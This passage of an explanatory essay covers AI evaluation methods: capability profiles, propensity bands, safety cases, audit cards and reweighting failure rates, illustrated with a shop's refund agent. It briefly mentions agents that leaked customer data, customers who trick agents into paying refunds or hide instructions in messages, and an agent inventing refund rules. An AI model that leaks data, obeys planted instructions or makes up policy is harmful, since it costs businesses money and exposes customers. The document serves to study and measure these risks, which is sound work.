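The system will probably fail the puzzle, because the puzzle needs level 4 logical reasoning and the system has level 2. Its comprehension is far better than the puzzle requires, but that doesn't make up for its weaker reasoning. It will probably handle the complaint, which is at least one level below its ability on every scale. The comparison also shows that for the system to solve the puzzle, either its logical reasoning has to improve or someone has to simplify the puzzle's logic.

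This can explain results that seem contradictory. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, discuss a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard part. The first score could be cited as evidence that the model can reason, and the second as evidence that it can't. The ratings show that the hard problems mostly need level 4 reasoning, while more of the easy ones need level 3. The model's ability is near these levels, where its curve is steepest, so a modest rise in demand causes a large fall in the score.

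### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models. Six were from OpenAI, ranging from the old Babbage-002 to GPT-4o and o1. Five were versions of Llama 3, and four were small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each model they trained a random forest, a standard type of predictor that combines many decision trees. The predictor takes a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, and gives the probability that the model will answer correctly.

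The predictors were scored on discrimination and calibration error. *Discrimination* (AUROC) is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. If the predictor gives a group of questions an 80% chance of success and the model gets 75% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.05.

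One of the two rival predictors was also a random forest, but it used numbers representing the words in the question instead of the demand levels. The other was a small Llama model, trained further to predict success directly from the text. Training the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, whereas training the demand-based one took four seconds on a laptop chip once the questions had ratings.

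The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Each cell lists discrimination, then calibration error.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand levels | Word representations | Further-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

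A buyer could also predict success from the model's average score, but this gives every question the same probability of success, so its discrimination is 0.5.

On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand levels are no better at discrimination than the Llama predictor. They are better when the material is unfamiliar, as it is in the shop's case. The predictor based on word representations does no better than chance on new benchmarks, presumably because it has learned which topics a model does well on, and a new benchmark has different topics.

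Even so, 0.75 means the predictor misorders one pair in four. Discrimination also falls more for models that reason at length before answering. For o1, it drops from 0.85 on individual questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it drops only from 0.88 to 0.83. Since the leading models now reason this way, o1's figures are probably the better guide to the discrimination a buyer would get today.

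Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. The predictor can learn what o1 finds difficult only from o1's mistakes, and o1 got 84% of the questions right. The predictor's calibration error on new benchmarks was still only 0.015, but a predictor can have a low calibration error without being able to distinguish the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. For example, a predictor that gave every question an 84% chance would be perfectly calibrated if the model got 84% right. A shop with such a predictor might forecast the total number of errors quite well and still have trouble choosing which complaints to send to staff.

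It is also unclear how much the 18 scales add to a general rating of difficulty. For the *Nature* version, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate how hard each question was from 1 to 5. A predictor that used only this rating had a discrimination of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new benchmarks. Using all the scales raises the figure for new benchmarks by only about 0.05. However, a single rating can't show which ability a system lacks, so the scales may still be useful for explaining performance even where they improve prediction only a little.

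#### Predicting from the profile alone

Each predictor in the table learned from a model's answers to thousands of questions and is separate from the model's capability profile, which is just 18 numbers. A developer could easily print those numbers in a model card, so it matters how well they predict success without a trained predictor.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a formula that subtracts each demand from the matching ability, turns the difference into a probability using the curve above (with k set to 1), and takes a kind of average of the 18 probabilities and a term for guessing. The best version had a discrimination of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the trained predictors. Its calibration error was 0.11, about ten times theirs. They tested the formula on the same questions that had produced the profiles, so it may do worse on new ones.

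In any average, strengths can hide a weakness. Without the guessing term, the formula gives the four-ability system a 73% chance of success on the complaint and still 57% on the logic puzzle. A person looking at the table would be much more pessimistic about the puzzle, because one missing ability is enough to fail it.

A developer who wants others to reuse its results should therefore publish the profile along with either the trained predictor or the individual answers and ratings needed to train one.

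#### Newer models

Secondhand accounts can overstate how well the method works. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure appears to be the discrimination score for GPT-4o rather than accuracy, and it comes from new questions in familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the discrimination scores are 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama 3.1 405B.

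The *Nature* version covers the same 15 models as the 2025 paper, all now old. Microsoft mentions that GPT-5 improves on models that don't reason at length, but gives no prediction scores for it. Today's strongest models would probably make too few mistakes on these questions for a predictor to learn much from them. Zhou and colleagues foresaw this and proposed adding harder questions, with a second set of descriptions that divides "5+" into levels from 5 to 10 and beyond. Old ratings below 5 would remain valid, so people could still compare new profiles with old ones.

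### Too much or too little of a propensity

A curve that only rises with ability makes sense for capabilities, because better logical reasoning should never make a system worse at a logic question. Propensities need a different curve, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* adapts the approach by giving each task an *ideal band*, a range within which a propensity leads to success.

Suppose a system can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. A very cautious system takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. The paper places the ideal band for this choice between −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. A system is most likely to succeed near the middle of the band and has about a 50% chance of success at either edge.

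The width of the band depends on the task. If a red pot contains $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. With $200 in the blue pot, only a much stronger preference would. A system with no colour preference can choose correctly every time in both cases.

The researchers multiply two curves of the kind used for abilities, one that rises at the lower edge of the band and one that falls at the upper edge. They rescale the result so that the highest probability is 1, however narrow the band. If there is no upper edge, the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve. A record could therefore describe abilities and propensities in the same mathematical terms.

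To test this, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that wrong answers would come mostly from propensity. Each question had two options that appealed to opposite extremes and a third that was a poor choice for everyone. GPT-4.1 rated where each band began and ended. The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and could measure how far each model shifted. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and abilities and propensities together gave better predictions than either alone.

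One of the four propensities is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. A refund agent with too much of it would invent a rule when the policy didn't cover a case, while one with too little would pass cases to staff that it could have settled. Whether a score is good or bad depends on the task, so the shop would want a different band of scores for a question about opening hours than for one about a customer's legal rights.

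The deliberately easy questions isolate the propensity, but they make the scores less suitable for reuse because a real complaint might be both difficult and tempting. Researchers can change a model's position on these scales, so a developer or buyer may be able to do so too, perhaps unintentionally. A propensity score should therefore come with a description of how the testers set up the model.

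### Matching profiles to jobs

The shop could rate its complaints because it has a file of them. Most employers don't have a collection of tasks that covers a whole job, and asking staff to rate everything they do on 18 scales would take too long. Prunty and colleagues tried a faster method in August 2026.

They used ADeLe's approach to profile six AI systems, but with their own list of 18 abilities. The abilities cover memory, control of attention and goals, understanding objects and space, and dealing with people. They chose basic abilities because an employer can assume that any adult applicant will remember an instruction given five minutes ago, but can't assume it of an AI system, even one with expert knowledge.

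Then they asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their work. They reasoned that people know what their own job involves but are poor judges of what an unfamiliar AI system can do. Jobs also change more slowly than models, so an employer could keep the answers and compare them with each new system's profile. Combining the answers with a profile gives a score for how well that system suits an activity.

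The AI systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families, and different work activities needed much the same core abilities. If these findings hold generally, the choice of which tasks to hand over may matter more than the choice of supplier, and the scores may distinguish between jobs less clearly than an employer would like.

The scores weight each capability by its importance to an activity, which doesn't capture how difficult the activity is. Suppose employees give memory 20% of the weight for an activity that needs memory at level 4. A system with level 2 memory and level 5 in everything else would get a weighted average of 4.4 out of 5, although it would usually fail. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets a required level. They recommend using the scores to choose what to try out, much as an employer might use an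 aptitude test to shortlist job candidates who must still complete a probation period.

### Where the profiles stop being reliable

#### Long tasks with tools

ADeLe's questions are all text. The researchers chose tasks with a single objective answer that software could check, and left out tasks that require long written answers. They acknowledge that few questions involve interaction or adapting to events. A profile is therefore much better evidence about whether the model can interpret a refund policy than about whether it can complete a refund.

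Errors build up over a long task. If an agent has to take 20 steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it will complete all 20 only 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and it never corrects them. The volume scale covers some of this because it rates how long a task takes, but the time a person needs to answer a written question isn't the same as the number of times an agent can go wrong. An agent's actions can also make its task harder. A bad database search, for example, changes what the agent has to deal with next, so nobody could rate that part of the difficulty in advance from the customer's message alone.

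#### The model that rates the questions

Replacing GPT-4o as the rater made little difference to the predictions. Discrimination on new benchmarks was 0.74 with ratings from DeepSeek-V3 and 0.71 with ratings from a small Llama model. GPT-4o's ratings also barely changed when the researchers shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions.

But the researchers trained new predictors for each rater, so a rater that was consistently too generous would have done little harm. Someone who reuses a stored profile doesn't have that protection. If one model rated the original questions and a stricter one rates the shop's complaints, the complaints will all seem too hard for the system. The record needs to name the rater and its version, and the shop should use that same version.

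Having a language model judge what language models find hard is also somewhat circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies descriptions that people wrote, and isn't the system under test. In ADeLe, however, GPT-4o was both the rater and a system under test. Zhou and colleagues checked whether it tended to fail the questions on which its ratings differed from the human ones. The average correlation was close to zero (−0.06), but the correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With only about 50 questions per scale, some of that spread is chance, but real biases in opposite directions could also be cancelling out in the average.

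GPT-4o also influenced which questions were in the test, because the researchers removed those it rated as certainly ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked. A person who reviewed 50 of the questions it rated as wrongly marked agreed on 32% of them, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about the rest. Some of the removed questions may just have been too hard for GPT-4o, and those would be the most useful for testing stronger models.

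The levels are rough. By the paper's general definition, a random group of 1,000 people should almost always include someone who can answer a level 3 question, which implies that about three people in a thousand can. But on the knowledge scales, level 3 also corresponds roughly to high school, and surely more people than that can answer a typical high-school question. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that nobody had calibrated the original levels against the world's population, either within a scale or between scales. They recalibrated the levels with results from human exams such as PISA, the international school test, and used a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would have done.

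After this adjustment, AI systems ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. The recalibration depends on the language model's estimates for billions of people who never took the exams, so the new levels are also approximate. Comparing a system's logical reasoning with a task's demand for it is still reasonable, because both are on the same scale. It is riskier to conclude from a raw profile that a system is better at logic than at history.

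#### The setup behind the profile

An ability score depends on how the testers ran the model, though not on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues gave most models no standing instructions, asked them to reason step by step and limited their answers to 2,000 tokens. They ran o1 at low reasoning effort, so a deployment that uses higher effort might be more capable than the o1 profile suggests, and one that limits the model to short, quick replies might be less capable.

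#### Ability and harm

The *Nature* version covers only capabilities and leaves scales for safety to future work. High ability scores do not guarantee safety, since some of the agents Baek and colleagues tested did their tasks well but still leaked customer data.

A system with a low ability score may still be useful to an attacker, because the score marks the level at which the system succeeds half the time, and an attacker may be satisfied with a much lower success rate. For example, if the curve has a steepness of 1, a system with an ability of 4.3 succeeds about 15% of the time on a harmful task that needs level 6. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success then has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

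## Stating the conditions under which a result holds

A capability profile depends on how the testers ran the model, as do refusal rates and benchmark scores. Before the shop can reuse any of these results, it has to compare the conditions of the test with its own, and it can do that only if the record states them. For a product like the refund agent, the record should give:

- the exact version of the model and of the software around it
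- the standing instructions, word for word
- the tools, and what each one permits, such as the largest refund the agent can pay
- who the users are, and how many of them want money they are not owed
- the kinds of input, such as typed messages, photographs or database entries
- the languages
- the safeguards in place, such as a filter on payments
- who oversees the system and what they can stop
- the scale of use

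Some of these conditions look minor but have large effects, as Cartagena and Teixeira found when they changed a few sentences of the standing instructions. Scale is easy to forget because it doesn't change how the agent handles any single complaint. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 complaints has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a test of 500, and a shop that settles 10,000 complaints a week should expect it about once a week.

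*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives researchers a template sentence for reporting how access to AI changed people's performance. They fill in the population and task, the kind of access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the study period, then state the scope beyond which the finding needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes further than the study did. The shop could adapt the sentence: "On 500 typed complaints in English from simulated customers, version 3 of the agent paid 1% of refunds wrongly; using this figure for real customers or other languages requires more evidence."

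### Finding out which conditions matter

A tester can copy the model version from a settings file, but has to find out how people work with the system some other way. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how an organisation can do this before it chooses any tests. Its example is an imaginary railway operator with 1,000 employees that wants an AI tool to rank applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. Recruiters can also ask the tool's chatbot about a candidate.

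1. The team collects what the organisation already has on paper, such as organisation charts, hiring figures, the vendor's documents, legal obligations and emails about why someone wanted an evaluation. It also lists the people who will choose the tool, use it, or gain or lose from it.
2. The team asks those people what matters to them, in interviews, workshops or surveys. A language model can search the documents for policies and unusual cases, but informal workarounds and time pressure rarely appear there, so someone has to talk to the staff.
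3. It groups the answers and turns them into *constructs*, which are defined properties that someone could measure. For example, the worry that employees will lean on the tool and lose their skills becomes "over-reliance".
4. It works out how the tool could produce each outcome and what an observer could look for. Recruiters in a hurry may accept the top-ranked candidates by default, while the ranking may ignore how well a person handles disruption on the line. An observer could count how often recruiters override the ranking, and note whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application.

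The team writes all this up in a Context Brief, along with the questions it couldn't answer. The brief separates questions that a computer test can settle from those that require watching people at work. Detecting over-reliance requires observation because no benchmark of the ranking tool would reveal it.

The brief does not set final metrics, so somebody still has to decide how many overrides would be reassuring. That is difficult because a low number could mean either that recruiters trust the tool too much or that its rankings are good. The railway could find out which by adding a few deliberately bad rankings and checking whether recruiters notice.

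The process would help the shop most in describing users and oversight. A written procedure might require a clerk to review every refund over $50. If interviews showed that clerks approve everything in busy weeks, the record should describe what the clerks actually do.

Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an invented railway can't show how the process works with real budgets and office politics. Many organisations lack the skills to run it, and their internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. Constructs such as over-reliance are also new to AI evaluation, so a team may leave out an important risk. The procedure is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it improves organisations' decisions.

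### Exclusions and expiry

The people who run a test also need to describe its context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for this. The card can be a separate document or part of a system card. Auditors state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work.

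The entries on scope are the most useful for reuse. Auditors record the exact version, what they included and deliberately excluded, any scaffolding and tools, and whether they had access with or without the safeguards. If a card lists payment tools as excluded, the shop won't conclude that there are no payment problems just because the report lists none.

Auditors should also give *obsolescence criteria*, the changes that would make the evaluation out of date, such as substantial further training, new components or a different deployment context. The checklist also mentions discoveries about similar systems, so a result can expire even if the system itself hasn't changed. If someone published a new trick for talking customer-service agents into paying refunds, the shop's earlier tests would be poor evidence that its agent could resist the trick. Some regulators require developers to update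 their reports after certain changes, but testers can set expiry conditions for any result.

Staufer and colleagues looked for this information in 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025. None stated obsolescence criteria. Seven specified the testers' access and resources, but only minimally. The scores reflect how fully a report described the process, so a report could get full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Practice may have improved since these reports were published. Outside pressure was weak at the time, as only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the researchers examined required or recommended that reports disclose access and resources.

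### Safety cases

Unlike a list of conditions, a *safety case* can show how each condition affects the conclusion. In it, a developer argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and gives evidence for each step. Industries such as energy and transport began to use safety cases after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics argued that companies could follow design rules without thoroughly assessing the safety of their systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them for the most capable AI systems. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise.

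Suppose the shop tests its finished agent on 500 simulated complaints, and the agent pays five refunds that the policy doesn't allow. The shop plans a trial with 1,000 claims a week. It could make the following case:

- *Claim:* Wrong payments will average no more than $2,500 a week.
- *Argument:* After five errors in 500, the true error rate is unlikely to be above 2.3%, or 23 wrong payments a week. The payment system limits each refund to $100, so the losses should average at most $2,300.
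- *Evidence:* The test transcripts, and a check that the payment system rejects anything over $100.
- *Scope:* The conditions of the test, a limit of $100 and 1,000 claims a week.

Because the conditions are stated, anyone can work out what a change would do. If the limit rises to $250 and the agent settles 10,000 claims a week, the same reasoning gives losses of up to $57,500. The original conclusion would no longer be justified, even if the agent's error rate stayed the same.

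Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a margin for expected improvements in capability, covering a year of better prompting and scaffolding plus some additional training. The developer has to prepare a new safety case only when improvements exceed that margin. The shop could get a similar margin by testing its agent on pushier customers than it expects, so that the result would still hold if dishonest claims rose modestly.

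Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The shop's case shows why the critics worry, because its precise-looking figure of $2,300 depends on real complaints resembling the simulated ones, and the shop has offered no evidence that they do.

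### Moving part of a safety case to another system

Writing a new safety case for every product would be slow, so Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and assembled a set of standard claims, arguments and types of evidence. Many of the claims include limits, such as the claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. Another type of claim requires the system to detect when it has left its tested conditions, and then stop or hand over to a person.

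Lee and colleagues treat each combination of claim, argument and evidence as a module. They write that a module can be reused in another system by replacing only the specific claim and the evidence. Their case study is a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. There were no correct scores to compare against, so the safety case had to show that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person paired with the AI, which was within the 5% limit for the new arrangement.

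Another department could use the same reasoning, but it would need its own bids, scoring rules and acceptable limit. It would also need to measure how often its own reviewers disagree, because the 3.0% came from other people doing a different job. Even the original department has evidence only from synthetic bids, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the system can be safely adopted. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, since two reviewers can agree on the wrong score.

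Sometimes the argument needs replacing too. A common argument is that human review will catch whatever an automated filter misses. This holds in a shop where clerks review a random sample of all refunds. It fails in a shop where clerks review only the refunds the filter has flagged, because they never see the ones it missed.

Arguments from similarity need particular care. Lee and colleagues warn that they weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context. In their example, a developer infers that a medical diagnosis tool is safe because it shares its architecture and data checks with one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface is new. The shop could similarly argue that it has only connected a well-tested chat model to some tools, but that wouldn't justify reusing the refusal rate measured in chat.

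Their module for updates relies partly on finding no statistically significant decline from the previous version. This is a weak standard when the test is small. If the shop's agent made five errors in 500 complaints before an update and nine in 500 afterwards, its error rate would have almost doubled, but the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. A safer approach is to decide in advance how much worse the agent may get, then test enough complaints to rule out a larger decline.

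### Parts built for an unknown system

Car manufacturers have long bought parts whose makers didn't know which vehicle they would go into. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and develops the part to be safe if they hold. For example, a chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. The company that builds the chip into a vehicle then has to check that the circuit exists and works. If an assumption is false, someone has to change the vehicle or the part, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

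The shop acts as the integrator, and the model's developer acts as the supplier. This division of work is sensible because the developer can't inspect every shop and the shop can't repeat all the developer's tests. But a chip maker can specify how its chip should behave far more completely than a developer can specify how a language model should behave. The developer may also update the model without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out, so the shop has to keep checking that it still has the version the developer tested.

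Engineers usually decide whether a part will fit by reading its interface control document, which covers things like power supply, connectors, data formats and operating temperature. *Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems* (Shadab and Salado, 2020) argues that a part containing AI needs a fuller description, because it can fit every connector, receive data in the right format and still behave wrongly. A traditional component often signals a malfunction, but an AI component may just keep producing bad output.

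Suppose the shop's returns database uses code 7 for "damaged in transit", and someone reassigns the code to "changed my mind". The agent can still read the database without an error message, but it starts paying refunds for the wrong reasons. Shadab and Salado therefore want the description to cover how the rest of the system filters and transforms information before it reaches the AI component. They would also include the contents of a model card, the component's sensitivity to change, the rules for human interaction and the methods used to verify the component.

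The proposal was work in progress, meant for machines that combine software and hardware, and it did not include a trial. Some of its fields, such as "degree of flexibility in solution space", are too abstract for a buyer to check. The field on how other components alter the inputs is much more practical. The shop could fill it in by listing the database fields the agent reads and what each code means.

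### A conditions entry for the refund agent

Three months into the trial, the shop has expanded the service and wants to know whether the 1% error rate still applies. Its record might contain the entry below. "Checked" means someone has confirmed that the condition still holds, "unchecked" means nobody has, and "false" means someone has found that it no longer does.

| Condition | In the test | In use now | Status |
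|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version | Same version in the logs | Checked |
| Instructions | Version 12 | Version 12 | Checked |
| Tools and permissions | Reads orders, pays up to $100 | Reads orders, pays up to $250 | False |
| Users | Simulated; one in five wants money not owed | Real; share of dishonest claims unknown | Unchecked |
| Inputs | Typed messages | Typed messages and photographs | False |
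| Language | English | English; other messages go to staff | Checked |
| Safeguards | Filter blocks payments to new bank accounts | Filter is on, but nobody has tested it since launch | Unchecked |
| Oversight | A clerk reads each case over $50 | Same rule, but nobody knows whether clerks follow it | Unchecked |
| Scale | 1,000 claims a week planned | 10,000 claims a week | False |

The entry should also list what the test excluded, such as customers who hide instructions to the agent in their messages. Its expiry conditions might be a new model version, a new tool, a newly published attack on similar agents, or the passing of six months.

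A result can still be useful when one of its conditions no longer holds. The higher payment limit may leave the error rate unchanged, but each mistake can now cost more and the larger sums may attract more fraud, so the shop has to recalculate its losses and find out how many dishonest claims it receives. But the test included no photographs, so the 1% figure is no evidence about complaints that contain them. The shop could run a new test with photographs, or it could send those complaints to staff, which might be cheaper and would make the condition true again for the agent.

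The unchecked conditions may be more dangerous than the false ones because nobody has a particular reason to act on them. They also take more work to check. Software can compare version numbers every day, but someone has to watch the clerks or plant a few refunds they should reject to find out whether they read the cases.

### Whether an incomplete list is worth having

No list of conditions is complete. Customers might start using AI assistants to write complaints, and those complaints could be more persuasive than any in the test. The shop's entry has a row for users, but nobody thought to record who or what wrote the messages. If every row were marked "checked", the shop might be overconfident, which is also the critics' objection to safety cases.

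The usual reply is that people can at least monitor the assumptions they have written down. Software can compare the shop's payment limit with the record, and staff can read a sample of conversations each month to estimate how many customers want money they aren't owed. Leaving out the list would make the known conditions harder to track without removing the unknown ones.

But stating an assumption achieves little if nobody monitors it, and Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring in operation. Monitoring the listed conditions also can't reveal a change in an unlisted one, so the shop needs to monitor outcomes too. If staff review 200 settled claims a week and the share of wrong refunds rises from 1% to 4% and stays there, the shop will know that something has changed, even if it hasn't yet noticed that customers are using AI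 assistants.

This works for refunds because mistakes are fairly common, each one costs little, and staff can recognise them afterwards. It works much less well for a data leak that nobody reports, or for harm so serious that one case is too many. For risks like these, restricting which records the agent can open would protect the shop better than adding rows to the table.

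## Reasoning from tested conditions to new ones

In the shop's test, one in five simulated customers dishonestly claimed money the shop didn't owe them. Nobody knows the share among real customers. If the agent makes more mistakes with dishonest claims than with honest ones, its overall error rate will rise as dishonest claims become more common, even if the agent hasn't changed. If the shop has a separate error rate for each kind of claim, it can calculate the overall rate for any share of dishonest claims without running another test.

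### When only the mix of requests changes

Suppose requests fall into several kinds, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on. Call the agent's failure rate on each kind rₖ, and that kind's share of the test pₖ. The failure rate for the whole test is the sum of each share times its failure rate:

test rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … = Σ pₖrₖ

In use, the kinds arrive in different shares, qₖ. If the agent still fails at the same rate on each kind, only the shares need replacing:

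rate in use = Σ qₖrₖ

The example below has two kinds, routine requests and hostile ones, which come from people trying to get money the shop doesn't owe them.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of test | Share × rate | Share in use | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Hostile | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| All requests | | 100% | 1.9% | 100% | 5.5% |

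The agent's overall failure rate nearly triples. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If requests are independent, the agent's reliability over ten requests falls from 83% to 57%.

Software engineers call the shares an *operational profile* and used this kind of calculation long before language models existed. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies the same weighted sum to nuclear reactor shutdown systems, where the kinds are different plant faults. A language model's performance can vary just as much between kinds. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on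 another, so a buyer could expect a score anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of questions.

That example comes from *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), which also separates two purposes of testing. Testers who want to find faults choose hard and suspicious cases, while testers who want to know how often a product will fail need cases in realistic proportions. A count of faults is a poor substitute for a failure rate. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults were of a type that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

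Reweighting lets one test serve both purposes. The shop could make half of its test requests hostile, to learn more about the requests that cause trouble, and then reweight the results to calculate the rate for a deployment in which only a tenth of requests are hostile.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The shop can't do any of this if the record gives only the overall failure rate. A rate of 1.9% at a 90/10 mix could come from an agent with the failure rates in the table, one that fails 1.9% of the time on both kinds of request, or one that never fails on routine requests and fails 19% of the time on hostile ones. At a 50/50 mix, those three agents would fail 5.5%, 1.9% and 9.5% of the time. Item-by-item results would show which of the three the shop has.

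The test must also have covered every kind of request the agent receives. The shop's agent now receives photographs, which the test left out. If one complaint in ten includes a photograph, one term in the weighted sum is 0.1 times an unknown number. Zhao points out that weighting cannot make up for observations that nobody collected.

The failure rate for each kind of request must also stay the same, and a new tool can change it. Suppose the shop lets its agent issue store credit as well as refunds, and hostile customers find credit easier to obtain. The failure rate on hostile requests rises from 10% to 25%, while the rate on other requests stays at 1%. At a 50/50 mix, the overall rate is now 13%, but the formula gives 5.5% if it uses the old rates. Gupta and colleagues' results on refusals suggest that such changes can be large and can differ between models.

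The correct answers can change even when the requests and the agent don't. If the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, customers may send the same messages, but an agent that still applies the old rule will get many of them wrong. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares this problem with a change in the mix of requests, using systems that answer only when they are confident enough. The test data were requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the answers the system gave were right. Reweighting with the correct shares raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

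Reweighting adjusts for changes in the mix of inputs, so it did not help when only the outcomes changed. Monitoring detected these changes slowly, catching a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

Users who adapt cause a subtler problem. A label such as "hostile" covers many different messages, and the 10% failure rate is an average over the ones in the test. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of an old model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Suppose a tenth of the hostile test messages use a trick that works 60% of the time, and the rest succeed about 4.4% of the time, for an average of 10%. If customers share the trick online until every hostile message uses it, the overall failure rate at a 50/50 mix will be 30.5%.

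If the shop divided hostile requests into narrower categories, it could do that calculation in advance, but only for tricks it has already tested. Attackers also adapt their messages to the defences they meet, so Zhao recommends a separate worst-case analysis of attacks. For the shop, a cap on payments limits the loss from each successful trick, including tricks nobody has thought of.

*Transportability*, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out in 2014, is the general theory of carrying findings from one setting to another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* explains that it requires an account of how the two settings differ and which causal relationships stay the same. The reweighting formula is a simple case in which only the shares differ. The arithmetic is easy, but judging whether only the shares differ requires knowledge of refunds,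 customers and the agent.

### How far the rate can move

A buyer who has only the overall rate can still put a limit on how much a change of mix could matter. The *total variation distance* between two mixes is half the sum of the changes in the shares. Here routine requests fall by 0.4 and hostile ones rise by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1|) = 0.4

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the standard result that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by no more than this distance. A failure rate is such an average, so the agent's failure rate could change by at most 40 percentage points. It actually changed by 3.6 points.

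The limit is so loose because it has to hold for every possible agent, including one that never fails on routine requests and always fails on hostile ones. That agent's failure rate would rise from 10% to 50%. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) uses a tighter version, which multiplies the distance by the gap between the highest and lowest possible values. The failure rates in the example are 9 points apart, and 9 × 0.4 is 3.6, the same as the actual change. The match is exact because there are only two kinds of request. With more kinds, the tighter limit can exceed the actual change. The tighter limit has modest practical use, because a buyer who knows the failure rate for each kind of request can reweight those rates instead.

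A buyer who knows the overall failure rate and both mixes can get a tighter bound than 40 points without a breakdown of the failures. The share of hostile requests grew fivefold, from 10% to 50%, and no other share grew by a larger factor, so the new failure rate can be at most five times the old one, or 9.5%. The agent whose failures all came from hostile requests reaches this limit.

This method fails when the test left out a kind of request, because no multiple of zero equals that kind's share of the new requests. The total variation distance still limits how much the failure rate can rise. If 5% of complaints now come with photographs and the rest are the same mixture as before, the distance is 0.05, and the failure rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points even if the agent gets every photograph wrong. A shop might accept that risk for small refunds without knowing anything about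 how the agent handles photographs.

To use any of these limits, the buyer must know how far apart the mixes are. With only two kinds of request, the shop can estimate this by sampling recent requests and counting the hostile ones, as long as staff can recognise them. The distance is much harder to establish for text in general. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that a small sample from deployment isn't enough to bound the distance if the documents could be of any sort. Customers may send thousands of rare kinds of message, and a sample of 200 will miss most of them.

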